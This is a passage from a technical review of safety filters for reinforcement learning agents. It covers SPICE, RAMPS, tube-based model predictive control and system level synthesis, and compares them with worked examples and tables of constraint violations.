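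The method cannot handle the car's position limit without such help. The acceleration has no effect on the next position, so the correct $g$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The prediction also has no term for motion that continues by itself, so it implies that a moving car with no acceleration stays where it is. Anderson and colleagues similarly object that one-step methods of this kind work only if the signal does not have too much inertia.

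### Working backwards from the limit

Anderson and colleagues designed their filter, SPICE, to look several steps ahead. They first fit a piecewise linear model to the recorded data. At each step, the filter replaces that model with a single linear approximation around the current state and proposed action, and a bound $\varepsilon$ on the error in each coordinate.

The filter then starts from the limit on the last predicted state. It substitutes the model's equation for that state and assumes the error within the bound that makes the limit hardest to satisfy. This turns the limit into a condition on the previous state and action. Repeating the substitution removes one future state at a time, until the condition involves only the current state and the planned actions. Computer scientists call the result a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on an input that guarantees a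 given property of the output. For a program that adds 1 to $x$, the weakest precondition for a positive result is $x > -1$.

Their version of the example with the car at 0.9 and a speed limit of 1 adds an error of up to 0.01 in either direction to each velocity update. The horizon is two steps. Since the worst error is $+0.01$, the limit $v_2 \le 1$ becomes $v_1 + 0.1a_1 + 0.01 \le 1$. Substituting $v_1 = 0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.01$ gives $0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1$, and the limit on $v_1$ gives $0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1$. The conditions on the actions are therefore

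$$a_0 \le 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8.$$

Both right-hand sides were 1 without the error. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 1, the filter reduces it to 0.9 and plans to brake at $-0.1$ on the next step. Anderson and colleagues give 0.8 as the answer, which is correct only if the car cannot brake on the second step.

When the safe region consists of several polyhedra, SPICE requires each plan to stay inside one of them. Suppose a robot on a flat surface is safe wherever $x \ge 2$ or $y \le 1$. If a plan could use either polyhedron at each step, the number of combinations would double with every step of the horizon. Keeping each plan inside one polyhedron leaves only two quadratic programs to solve. This rules out some safe plans, but the robot can still move from one polyhedron to the other by entering their overlap, where $x \ge 2$ and $y \le 1$, under one plan and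 leaving it under a later one.

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on ten simulated tasks with a horizon of five steps. They compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which uses no dynamics model, and with CSC-MBPO. The comparison with CSC-MBPO is more informative because that method differs from SPICE only in its filter, which uses a neural network to estimate each action's long-term risk and has the agent draw new actions until one passes. Taking the geometric mean across tasks, CPO had 9.5 times as many violations as SPICE, and CSC-MBPO had 3.8 times as many.

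Most of SPICE's advantage over CSC-MBPO comes from two tasks. SPICE had 6 violations to CSC-MBPO's 2,389 on mountain-car, and 2 to its 124 on an obstacle task. Without these two tasks, the average ratio falls from 3.8 to about 1.1. CSC-MBPO was safer on three tasks, including cruise control, where it had 137 violations and SPICE had 286. SPICE also had more than 1,000 violations on each of three tasks, so its margin was far from a guarantee in practice. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may have been too inaccurate, and that a network trained on long-term risk may detect dangers more than five steps away.

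The linear approximation is accurate only in a fairly small region around the current state. A longer plan may leave that region, which limits the planning horizon.

### One model and a barrier condition

Ambadkar and colleagues replace the local approximations with one linear model for the whole state space. Their filter, RAMPS, can use a linear regression on the original state or a linear model of a lifted state. Because the model has to fit everywhere, its error bound will usually be larger than that of a good local approximation. But the bound still holds when a plan moves away from the current state, provided that the data cover the states the plan reaches. RAMPS estimates $\varepsilon$ from the model's one-step errors on separate validation data. The agent then trains with the filter in place, and RAMPS uses the new data to refit the model and update $\varepsilon$.

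RAMPS uses a control barrier function, which is non-negative inside the safe set and which the actions must not allow to fall too fast. For a limit written as $p^\top x + b \le 0$, this function is the remaining clearance, $d(x) = -(p^\top x + b)$. If $\hat{x}_1$ is the predicted next state, the one-step condition is

$$d(\hat{x}_1) \;\ge\; \lambda\, d(x_0) + \varepsilon\|p\|_1.$$

Here $\|p\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $p$. If no coordinate of the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the error can reduce the clearance by at most $\varepsilon\|p\|_1$. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the system may approach the limit. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the true clearance can shrink by at most 10% per step.

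The car at 0.9 has a clearance of 0.1 from the speed limit. SPICE allows an acceleration of up to 0.9 on the next step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the predicted clearance must be at least $0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06$, so RAMPS allows up to 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it must be at least $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1$, so the car may not accelerate at all. The barrier condition therefore makes the filter act earlier and more gently than a plain limit would, but the car loses some speed.

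Over several steps, the condition for step $j$ becomes

$$d(\hat{x}_j) \;\ge\; \lambda^j d(x_0) + E_j, \qquad E_j = \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \varepsilon\,\|p^\top A^k\|_1.$$

The error recursion gives the margin $E_j$, which is the worst-case accumulated error for this limit. For the car's speed limit, each step adds 0.01, so the margin after five steps is 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the required clearance is $0.059 + 0.05 = 0.109$. This is more than the current clearance of 0.1, so the plan has to slow the car slightly.

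*Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, by the same team (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues), presents a filter called SPARKD and derives this margin by working backwards through the model. SPICE and RAMPS therefore subtract the same amount if they have the same linear model and the same $\varepsilon$. RAMPS differs from SPICE mainly in using one global model, in the factor $\lambda$, and in how it chooses the horizon.

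### Actions with a delayed effect

The relative degree of a limit is the number of steps before the current action can affect it. It is 1 for the car's speed limit and 2 for its position limit. Ambadkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pendulum whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, with a limit on the angle. A motor applies a torque, and with a time step of $\Delta t$, a mass of $m$ and a length of $\ell$, the matrices are

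$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \Delta t \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \dfrac{3\Delta t}{m\ell^2} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad p = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The torque has no effect on the angle after one step, because $p^\top B = 0$. Its effect after two steps is nonzero, $p^\top AB = 3\Delta t^2/(m\ell^2)$, so the relative degree is 2. A one-step filter can predict that the next angle will be too large, but no torque can change that angle. Ambadkar and colleagues call a state where this happens a trap, and Thomas and colleagues call it an irrecoverable state.

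RAMPS checks each limit from the step equal to its relative degree up to the horizon. The version in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) starts every check at step 1, which can needlessly make the problem unsolvable. For example, when the car is at 9.85 with a velocity of 0.9, its clearance from the line will fall from 0.15 to 0.06 on the next step whatever action it takes. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a check at step 1 would require a clearance of at least 0.135.

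Starting at step 2 does not help much in this state if $\lambda$ remains at 0.9. Full braking leaves a clearance of 0.02 after two steps, but the condition requires at least $0.9^2 \times 0.15 = 0.12$, even without an error margin. The car can still stop in time, as the three-step check with an exact model showed, but full braking satisfies the barrier condition only for $\lambda$ below about 0.37. A filter with a high $\lambda$ must therefore start braking before the car reaches such a state. This fits a finding by Ambadkar and colleagues that too strict a $\lambda$ reduces both safety and reward, because the quadratic program can then have no solution.

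### Choosing a horizon and a fallback

For a given horizon, RAMPS solves the usual quadratic program, with the barrier conditions in place of the plain limits and with bounds on the actions. It uses binary search to find the longest horizon that has a solution, trying a longer one after each success and a shorter one after each failure. This works because any plan that passes the check for a long horizon also passes it for shorter ones. The shortest permitted horizon is the largest relative degree among the limits, and Ambadkar and colleagues set the longest to 5.

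The margins and matrix products do not depend on the current state, so the filter can compute them once after each model update, according to the documentation for the published code (Ambadkar, *RAMPS*). At run time it only has to insert the current state and solve small quadratic programs, which helps explain why the computation takes less than half a millisecond per step on average.

Shortening the horizon when the longer problem has no solution is a reasonable compromise if the margin is too large, but it can make the filter brake too weakly if the danger is real. Suppose the car is at 9.80 with a velocity of 1.2, ignoring the margin and $\lambda$. Even full braking at $-5$ cannot keep it behind the line at 10 for three steps. A two-step plan exists with a first acceleration of $-4$, so the search stops at a horizon of 2, and the filter brakes at $-4$ if the agent proposes a higher acceleration.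 The car then overshoots the line by 0.03, even if it brakes fully from the second step on. Full braking from the start would have limited the overshoot to 0.01.

If no horizon has a solution, a backup policy takes over. This happened in fewer than 2% of steps in tests by Ambadkar and colleagues. SPICE also has a backup controller, which Anderson and colleagues describe as simplistic and not always safe.

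SPARKD reduces the need for a backup by adding slack variables, which let the plan break a limit at a very large penalty. The quadratic program then always has a solution, and in the example above that solution would be full braking, which minimizes the total violation. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also relaxes the barrier conditions with slack variables, in a controller for a simulated robot. SPARKD requires zero slack at the first step and treats the first action as safe if this requirement is met. For a limit with a relative degree of 2, however, the first action cannot affect the first step, so meeting the requirement does not show that the action was a good choice.

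### How the margin limits the horizon

With a time step of 0.05, the margin for the pendulum's angle after $H$ steps is

$$E_H = \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} (1 + 0.05k) = \varepsilon\left(H + 0.05\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\right).$$

The margin is $5.5\varepsilon$ after 5 steps and about $111\varepsilon$ after 50. Making the horizon ten times as long makes the margin about twenty times as large, because velocity errors feed into the angle, as they do into the car's position.

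The matrix above leaves out gravity, which Ambadkar and colleagues put into a separate term proportional to the sine of the angle. A linear model with a constant offset cannot represent that term exactly, but near the upright position the sine almost equals the angle, so a fitted $A$ would include gravity's effect. With their formula, a length of 1 and a gravitational acceleration of 10, the lower left entry of $A$ becomes 0.25. The margin is then $5.6\varepsilon$ after 5 steps, almost the same as before, but about $1{,}290\varepsilon$ after 50, because an upright pendulum is unstable and amplifies errors.

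Ambadkar and colleagues tested SPARKD on a pendulum that had to stay within 0.4 radians of upright. If the margin exceeds 0.4, no predicted angle is acceptable. Staying below that limit requires an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.07 for a horizon of 5 and, when gravity is included, below 0.0003 for a horizon of 50. The reported mean squared one-step error for this task is 0.0016, so the typical error is 0.04 and the largest is at least that. If these figures are in the same units as the angle, the margin would exceed 0.4 within nine steps.

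One reason for choosing a horizon of 5 steps was that the predictions deteriorated quickly. For the pendulum, the model explained 98% of the variance one step ahead, 89% after 5 steps, 70% after 20 and 37% after 50. For SafeHopper, a simulated hopping robot, the figures at the same horizons were 98%, 81%, 72% and 51%. These are averages over test predictions, so they don't directly measure the worst-case margin, but they also support using a short horizon.

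Anderson and colleagues found that with a horizon of 1, SPICE often reached states with no safe action left. Longer horizons steadily reduced violations on the obstacle task, but very long horizons increased them on cruise control, mountain-car and one of the road tasks. The accumulated margin then left the quadratic program without a solution more often, and the backup controller had to act. A larger margin can therefore make a filter less safe.

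### Violations during training

Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on the pendulum and four simulated walking or running robots. They compared it with SPICE and three algorithms that limit the expected cost of violations: Sauté RL, CUP and P3O. The table shows total violations during training, and "failed" means that training stopped or that the agent never completed a safe episode. "Linear" means a regression on the original state, and "lifted" means a linear model of a lifted state. PPO and SAC are standard algorithms for training the agent.

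| Method | Pendulum | SafeCheetah | SafeHopper | SafeHumanoid | SafeAnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté RL | 91 ± 22 | 183 ± 25 | 703 ± 78 | 319 ± 106 | 1221 ± 203 |
| CUP | 184 ± 225 | 122 ± 22 | 673 ± 63 | 172 ± 90 | 1883 ± 221 |
| P3O | 173 ± 166 | 185 ± 8 | 620 ± 6 | 183 ± 45 | 1481 ± 446 |
| SPICE, linear | 495 ± 128 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| SPICE, lifted | 87 ± 8 | 169 ± 70 | 459 ± 105 | failed | failed |
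| RAMPS, linear, PPO | 69 ± 6 | 7 ± 7 | 193 ± 44 | 137 ± 134 | 162 ± 42 |
| RAMPS, lifted, PPO | 53 ± 6 | 26 ± 17 | 172 ± 15 | 154 ± 25 | 111 ± 23 |
| RAMPS, lifted, SAC | 25 ± 26 | 21 ± 4 | 49 ± 10 | 11 ± 7 | 242 ± 38 |

With PPO, RAMPS had about 70% fewer violations on SafeHopper than the best of the three constrained algorithms, and about 90% fewer on SafeAnt. It had no clear advantage on SafeHumanoid, the largest system, with 137 ± 134 and 154 ± 25 violations compared with 172 ± 90 for CUP. RAMPS with SAC had 11 ± 7 there, but the table doesn't show how much of that improvement comes from the filter and how much from the change of learning algorithm. None of the three constrained algorithms used SAC, and SPICE, which Anderson and colleagues built on SAC, failed on this task. On SafeAnt, using SAC instead of PPO more than doubled RAMPS's violations.

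Ambadkar and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results on SafeHumanoid to a known weakness of algorithms that learn only from their latest data. Such algorithms can become unstable when the system carries out a different action from the one the policy proposed. This explanation is plausible, but it limits the claim that a filter works with any learning algorithm.

RAMPS had a clearer advantage in a second SafeHumanoid test, which limited 21 velocities at once, 3 for the body's movement and 18 for the joints. RAMPS had 256 violations, while each constrained algorithm had more than 3,000. It also reached a reward of about 5,000, compared with about 500 for the others.

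The results partly support the idea that a crude model is enough. Linear regression was about as safe as the lifted model on SafeHopper and SafeHumanoid, and safer on SafeCheetah, but it had more violations on the pendulum and SafeAnt. It earned less reward on SafeCheetah because its larger error bound made the filter change actions more drastically. Every version had some violations, though, and a real robot could not survive 100 serious falls during training.

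Most of these tasks are weak tests of looking several steps ahead. The limits in SafeHopper and SafeCheetah, and all 21 in the second SafeHumanoid test, are on velocity, which a force normally changes within one step. The pendulum's angle limit is a better test of delayed effects. On that task, RAMPS with the lifted model and PPO had 53 violations, compared with 87 for SPICE with a lifted model.

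Ambadkar and colleagues attribute RAMPS's advantage over SPICE to its explicit accounting for model error. SPICE also accounts for model error, with the same margin for a given linear model, so the factor $\lambda$, the horizon search and the backup are more likely explanations. Results for SPARKD also suggest that the margin is not the reason. SPARKD has the worst-case margin and slack variables but neither $\lambda$ nor a horizon search, and with PPO it had 161 ± 20 violations on SafeHopper, close to the 172 ± 15 of RAMPS. The three constrained algorithms had almost identical counts on that task in both sets of tests, so comparing results across the two sets is at least reasonable. Avoiding an unsolvable quadratic program, whether by a shorter horizon or by slack variables, may matter more than the barrier condition.

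### The contribution of the margin

Ambadkar and colleagues also changed one part of RAMPS at a time. Removing the margin had the largest effect. Without it, violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings. This is the most direct evidence for using an error margin with a linear model, but it does not show that the worst-case formula is better than a margin chosen by hand, like the one Dalal and colleagues used.

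Ambadkar and colleagues found that both safety and high reward required setting $\varepsilon$ to a high-confidence bound, the 99th percentile of the measured errors. The benefit to reward is surprising because a larger margin restricts the agent more. They suggest that the agent learns better in a more stable environment.

A weakness of the formula is that it uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every coordinate. In a state with hundreds of entries, the coordinate with the largest error determines the margin for all of them, unless the engineer first rescales the data. The effect appears even in the pendulum, whose angle changes by the velocity times the time step. A linear model can reproduce that change almost exactly, so nearly all of the error is in the velocity. Counting only that error reduces the margin for the angle after five steps from $5.5\varepsilon$ to $0.5\varepsilon$. An engineer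 can correct for this by measuring a separate error bound for each coordinate and weighting the entries of $p^\top A^k$ by those bounds. This makes the quadratic program no harder to solve.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a lifted linear model with a tightened barrier condition. It estimates the margin from projected errors, meaning the part of each error that acts on the barrier condition. An error that moves the system parallel to a limit therefore adds nothing to the margin for that limit.

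## The case for correcting errors inside the prediction

The margin in RAMPS grows with the horizon because the calculation treats the plan as a fixed list of actions. In practice the filter measures the state after every step and plans again, so a car that picks up too much speed on a downhill road will brake harder on the next step. A margin that leaves out these corrections overstates the danger. In tube MPC, engineers include the corrections in the prediction and allow only for the error that remains.

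### A planned action and a correction

The planned state $z$ follows the linear model without any error, so $z' = Az + Bv + c$, where $v$ is the planned action. The system carries out

$$u = v + K(x - z),$$

where $x$ is the measured state. The constant matrix $K$ turns the deviation from the plan into a correction. Subtracting the planned next state from the real one gives a rule for the error $e = x - z$:

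$$e' = (A + BK)\,e + w.$$

Without feedback, the matrix in this equation was $A$ alone, which physics determines. The engineer chooses $K$, so errors can shrink even in a system that would otherwise amplify them.

For a system with a single state, $x' = 1.1x + u + w$, feedback with gain $K = -0.6$ makes the error follow $e' = 0.5e + w$. Each step halves the old error and adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new one-step error, so the total stays within $2\varepsilon$ at any horizon. Without feedback, it could reach about $16\varepsilon$ after 10 steps and $1{,}160\varepsilon$ after 50. However, an error of $2\varepsilon$ requires a control correction of $1.2\varepsilon$, so the planned action has to stay at least that far from its limits.

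Suppose the car's velocity error per step is at most 0.01, as on the downhill road, and $K = (-100, -20)$. Each one-step error then disappears within two more steps, and the position is never off by more than 0.001. Without feedback, it could be off by 1.2 after 50 steps. The corrections use at most 0.3 of the 5 units of braking.

The filter must hold this reserve at every horizon, but the benefit is small at short ones. In the three-step check at position 9.85, feedback reduces the margin from 0.003 to 0.001 but limits planned braking on the second step to $-4.7$. The first acceleration must therefore be $-3.7$ or lower, which is slightly stricter than the $-3.65$ required without feedback. A filter that looks only five steps ahead, like RAMPS, may gain little from feedback unless the system amplifies errors quickly.

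### Tubes and invariant sets

A set $\Omega$ of errors is robust positively invariant if every error in $\Omega$ remains in $\Omega$ after the next step, for every $w$ within its bound. In the scalar example, $\Omega$ is the interval from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$, because feedback halves an error of $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and $w$ adds at most $\varepsilon$. Copies of $\Omega$ around each planned state form a tube, which contains the real state as long as the system follows the plan.

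Control engineers developed the method in the early 2000s. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001) tightened the limits on the planned states to allow for the errors that remain under a fixed feedback rule. Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues (2004) described the possible states as a tube of sets around the plan. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) let the optimizer choose where in the tube the measured state lies at the start.

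A poor choice of $K$ can produce a wide tube even if the spectral radius of $A + BK$ is below 1, because $A + BK$ may be strongly coupled.

### A tube-based filter, line by line

Wabersich and Zeilinger use a tube to check the actions of a learning agent. If the agent proposes $u^*$, their filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & \|u - u^*\| \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i, \\
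& z_i \in X \ominus \Omega, \quad v_i \in U \ominus K\Omega, \\
& z_H \in S_f \ominus \Omega, \\
& x - z_0 \in \Omega, \\
& u = v_0 + K(x - z_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines do the same job as in a filter without a tube.

$X$ is the safe set and $U$ is the set of permitted actions. The symbol $\ominus$ denotes shrinking, so $X \ominus \Omega$ contains the states that remain in $X$ when any error from $\Omega$ is added. This constraint tightening is the same at every step of the plan. The set $U$ shrinks by $K\Omega$, which contains every correction the feedback might need.

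$S_f$ is the terminal set, from which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. The planned state must end far enough inside it that the real state ends there too. The simplest choice is $\Omega$ itself with the controller $u = Kx$, which requires the planned state to end at exactly zero.

The condition on $x - z_0$ lets the plan start at any state $z_0$ whose difference from the measured state $x$ lies in $\Omega$. The action in the last line then includes a correction for that difference.

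In the scalar example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1, let the safe states lie between $-1$ and 1, and let actions lie between $-0.5$ and 0.5. Planned states must then stay within 0.8 of zero and planned actions within 0.38. At $x = 0.6$ the agent proposes 0.3, which could bring the state to 1.06. The filter reduces the action to 0.24. The planned states are 0.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, and the first action is $0.36 - 0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.24$. The tube adds no unnecessary restriction here, because any larger action could take the state past 1 on the next step. A margin without feedback would exceed 1 after eight steps and leave no acceptable planned state.

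Wabersich and Zeilinger allow $S_f$ to be any set from which the system can stay safe, even if the state leaves $S_f$ on the way. The problem may then have a solution at one step and none at the next. If it has none, the system follows the filter's last stored plan with feedback. It applies $v_1 + K(x - z_1)$, then $v_2 + K(x - z_2)$, and so on, measuring $x$ again each time. If the problem still has no solution when the plan runs out, the controller for the terminal set takes over. The stored plan remains usable because the tube contains the real state whatever errors have occurred since.

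### Why one plan guarantees the next

With a stricter terminal set, the filter does not need the stored plan. Suppose a controller can keep the planned state inside a set $X_f$, which lies within the tightened limits, using only actions from $U \ominus K\Omega$. If every plan must end in $X_f$, a solution now guarantees a solution at every later step (recursive feasibility). The proof constructs each next plan from the current one.

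1. The filter has found planned states $z_0, \dots, z_H$ and actions $v_0, \dots, v_{H-1}$, and the system carries out $v_0 + K(x - z_0)$.
2. The real next state differs from $z_1$ by $(A + BK)(x - z_0) + w$. The old error $x - z_0$ was in $\Omega$, and $\Omega$ is robust positively invariant, so the new error is in $\Omega$ as well. The next plan may therefore start at $z_1$.
3. The remaining states $z_1, \dots, z_H$ and actions $v_1, \dots, v_{H-1}$ satisfy the tightened limits, as they did before.
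4. This plan is one step too short. Its last state $z_H$ is in $X_f$, so the terminal controller supplies a permitted action that leads to another state in $X_f$.
5. The extended plan satisfies every constraint, so the new problem has at least one solution.

The same argument applies at every later step. The real state stays safe because it is the sum of a planned state in $X \ominus \Omega$ and an error in $\Omega$. In the scalar example, the next real state lies between 0.8 and 1, and the plan 0.8, 0.5, 0.17, 0, 0 is valid from every point in that range. The filter may well choose a different plan, since the agent will have proposed a new action.

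The proof does not help if the first search fails, so the system has to start in a state for which a plan exists. Because RAMPS has no terminal set and a solution at one step does not guarantee one at the next, it needs a horizon search and a backup policy.

### A test with wrong coefficients

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper, whose position had to stay between $-1$ and 1 and velocity between $-0.4$ and 1. The filter's model had errors of 20% in its physical parameters. They calculated an elliptical $\Omega$ from 600 measured transitions, which they consider valid with probability 0.97. They replaced the learning agent with a sum of two sine waves, a signal that produces informative data for fitting a model. Without the filter, these actions broke the limits within the first few steps. With a horizon of 20 steps, the filter kept the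 system within the limits and intervened only near the edge of the region where it could find a plan.

The tube used up much of the available room. The ellipse extended 0.15 in position and 0.29 in velocity, which reduced the range of the planned velocity from 1.4 to 0.83. The corrections could require up to 1.4 of the permitted action of 2.5, which left less than half for the plan.

The filter can become somewhat less restrictive by enlarging the terminal set during operation. If two states have safe plans, the average of the two plans is a safe plan for the state halfway between them, because the model is linear and the limits are convex. The filter can therefore add the planned states from earlier solutions, and all states between them, to the terminal set. With a horizon of 10, the enlarged set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

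### When the error grows with the state

All the model error in this test came from wrong coefficients, so it grew with the state. It was zero when the mass was at rest at position 0, but 0.09 at position $-1$ and velocity 1. A tube of fixed size has to allow for the largest error at every state.

Suppose that the coefficient in the scalar example could be anything from 1.05 to 1.15, and that noise adds at most 0.02. For states up to 1, the one-step error can reach 0.07, so a fixed tube extends 0.14 to each side. But if the planned state stays at $z$, the feedback leaves at most 0.55 of the old error at each step, and the total cannot exceed

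$$\frac{0.05\,|z| + 0.02}{1 - 0.55}.$$

This is 0.13 at $z = 0.8$ but 0.044 at zero. The fixed tube is therefore about three times as wide as necessary around zero, where the plan has to end.

A homothetic tube reduces this waste. Its cross-sections all have the same shape, but the optimizer chooses the size of each one, so the tube can narrow as the plan approaches zero. This freedom can add many optimization variables. In an example from *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019), a homothetic tube had a final size of 0.75 and needed 18,173 variables. A simpler flexible tube had a final size of 0.83 and needed 266, and planning without a tube needed 14.

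### Discarding models that the data contradict

A filter can also narrow the tube by learning the coefficients while the system runs. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) uses set-membership estimation for this. The filter starts with a set of coefficient values known to contain the true ones. After each step, it discards every value that is consistent with the new measurement only if the disturbance exceeded the assumed bound.

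Suppose the coefficient in the scalar example lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and $w$ is at most 0.1. If the state is 1, the action is $-0.5$ and the next state is 0.65, the coefficient must be within 0.1 of 1.15, which narrows the range to between 1.05 and 1.25. A measurement at a state of 0.1 would only place the coefficient within 1 of the estimate, which would rule out nothing. The filter therefore narrows the range most when the state is large, which is also when a wrong coefficient causes the largest prediction errors.

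A plan that is safe for every value in a set is also safe for every value in any subset of it. Each update can therefore only enlarge the region in which the filter finds a plan, and the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. Exact updates would make the description of the parameter set longer at every step, so the filter can replace the set with the smallest cube that contains it. This requires solving two small linear programs per parameter.

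Didier and colleagues simulated chains of three and eight masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness, with 6 and 16 state dimensions respectively. For each filter, the table gives the percentage of the volume within the limits from which it could find a plan.

| Filter | 3 masses | 8 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tube of Wabersich and Zeilinger | 38% | not computable |
| Adaptive filter at the start | 62% | 24% |
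| Adaptive filter after 150 steps | 75% | 48% |
| Adaptive filter after 150 steps, larger terminal set | 79% | 53% |

With three masses, the largest improvement came from treating the stiffness values as unknown parameters instead of counting their effect as a larger disturbance, and it appeared before the filter had learned anything. With eight masses, the set of possible values for that larger disturbance was so complicated that Didier and colleagues could not compute $\Omega$ for the fixed tube.

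The test favored learning because each measurement was very informative. The remaining disturbance was at most 0.001, compared with limits of 2.3 on the states. In the larger system, the filter took 340 milliseconds per step on average, but the steps were 200 milliseconds apart, so this implementation could not have run in real time.

### Tubes that hold with high probability

A worst-case tube needs a bound on every error, but normally distributed noise is unbounded. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) therefore constructs one set for the accumulated model error and another for the accumulated noise. If the first set is valid with probability $p_\theta$, and the second contains the accumulated noise at any given step with probability $p_s$, their sum contains the total error with probability at least $p_\theta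 p_s$.

The resulting tube can be much narrower than a worst-case tube. In the scalar example with feedback, suppose $w$ is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The accumulated error then has a standard deviation of at most 0.058, and at any given step it has a 98% probability of being within 0.13. A worst-case tube that cuts the noise off at three standard deviations would extend to 0.30.

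This version has to start each new plan at the state $z_1$ of the previous plan. If the filter chose the starting point using the newly measured state, the error would no longer have the distribution that the tube is based on. The restriction also makes recursive feasibility easy to prove, because the noise never enters the planned states.

Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to follow a winding path without leaving a narrow road. They fit the linear model to 30 seconds of driving and used 98% tubes. In the first 30 learning episodes, the car often left the road without the filter and never did with it. The tightening reduced the highest planned acceleration from 2 to 0.44 m/s². Over 100 experiments, the agent on average learned slightly more slowly with the filter and ended with slightly worse performance.

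The 98% guarantee applies to each step separately, so in a 60-step episode it would allow an average of 1.2 steps outside the limits. The simulation had no such steps, which is better than the theory guarantees.

### Choosing the feedback together with the plan

The best $K$ depends on the plan. In a stable system with a coefficient of 0.9, errors can approach $10\varepsilon$ without feedback, but no control effort goes to corrections. With $K = -0.4$, the error limit falls to $2\varepsilon$ and corrections need up to $0.8\varepsilon$ of control effort. With $K = -0.9$, the limit is $\varepsilon$ and corrections need up to $0.9\varepsilon$. A plan that passes close to the edge of the safe set needs strong corrections, while a plan that uses nearly full control effort leaves room only for weak ones.

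It would be better to choose $K$ and the plan together. But the error after several steps contains powers of $A + BK$, so the joint problem is not convex. System level synthesis avoids these powers by optimizing the effects of each error instead of $K$. Let the matrix $\Phi^x_{k,j}$ describe the effect of the error $w_j$ on the state at step $k$, and let $\Phi^u_{k,j}$ describe the correction that the system makes for it at that step. The action is then

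$$u_k = v_k + \sum_{j<k} \Phi^u_{k,j}\,w_j,$$

and the effects follow the linear model:

$$\Phi^x_{k+1,j} = A\,\Phi^x_{k,j} + B\,\Phi^u_{k,j}, \qquad \Phi^x_{j+1,j} = I.$$

These constraints are linear because they multiply the unknown matrices only by the constants $A$ and $B$. The margins are sums of norms of the unknown matrices, so the problem remains convex. The system can make the corrections because it determines each $w_j$ one step later by comparing the measured state with the prediction.

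Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, show that a tube with a fixed $K$ is a special case of optimizing the responses, so optimizing them never requires more restrictive margins than that $K$ does. However, the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon. They propose a compromise in which the response depends only on how long ago an error occurred, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the horizon.

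They compared the three approaches on a system with two state variables and a horizon of 10. For the fixed tube, they chose the $K$ that gave the smallest tightening. The second column of the table follows from their formulas. The third column gives the size of the disturbance in the first state variable at which the method no longer found a plan from any state. Cost combines deviation from the target with control effort and is averaged over 10,000 noisy runs.

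| Feedback | Variables | Disturbance with no plan | Mean cost | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $K$ | 33 | 0.13 | 30.4 | 7 ms |
| Compromise | 198 | 0.15 | 26.4 | 33 ms |
| Fully optimized | 363 | 0.16 | 24.6 | 53 ms |

Full optimization tolerated somewhat larger disturbances and reduced the cost by 19%, but took nearly eight times as long. The fixed tube could still be the better choice for a filter that has to react within a few milliseconds. Optimizing the feedback may be more worthwhile over long horizons and with uncertain coefficients. *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis* (2019) extends the method to uncertain $A$ and $B$. In the paper's tests, it was less conservative than tube MPC, especially over long horizons.

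### Large systems and real robots

A fair objection is that these methods have mostly worked on small systems. A polyhedral $\Omega$ can need very many faces in high dimensions. Wabersich and Zeilinger use ellipses because they are easier to compute, but an ellipse fits poorly inside limits with flat faces, which makes the tightening larger. System level synthesis needs no $\Omega$, but by Sieber and colleagues' formula, full optimization for SafeHumanoid with a horizon of 5 would involve about 1.9 million variables, while RAMPS has 85.

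Faster hardware has weakened this objection. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, run system level synthesis on a graphics processor. The algorithm alternates between planning a path with the current margins and updating the feedback and margins for that path. It combines neighboring steps in parallel instead of working through the horizon one step at a time, as earlier algorithms do, so the number of sequential stages grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. On a simulated car, it took about as long as an earlier solver at 10 steps, but at 500 steps it took 0.2 seconds while the earlier solver took 35.

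Fang and Chou report that computing robust controllers took an average of 20 milliseconds in tests that included a simulated humanoid with 75 state dimensions. They also ran whole-body control at 50 updates per second on a real four-legged robot with 61 state dimensions, and it crossed an obstacle field without a collision. The crossing does not show how much the margins contributed, since a controller without them might also have avoided the obstacles.

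These results apply only partly to a filter with one learned linear model. Fang and Chou start from a nonlinear model and compute a new linear approximation along the planned path at every update. Their margins cover a bounded disturbance but not, formally, the approximation error. They note that the margins could include this error, but that doing so would make the controller more conservative.

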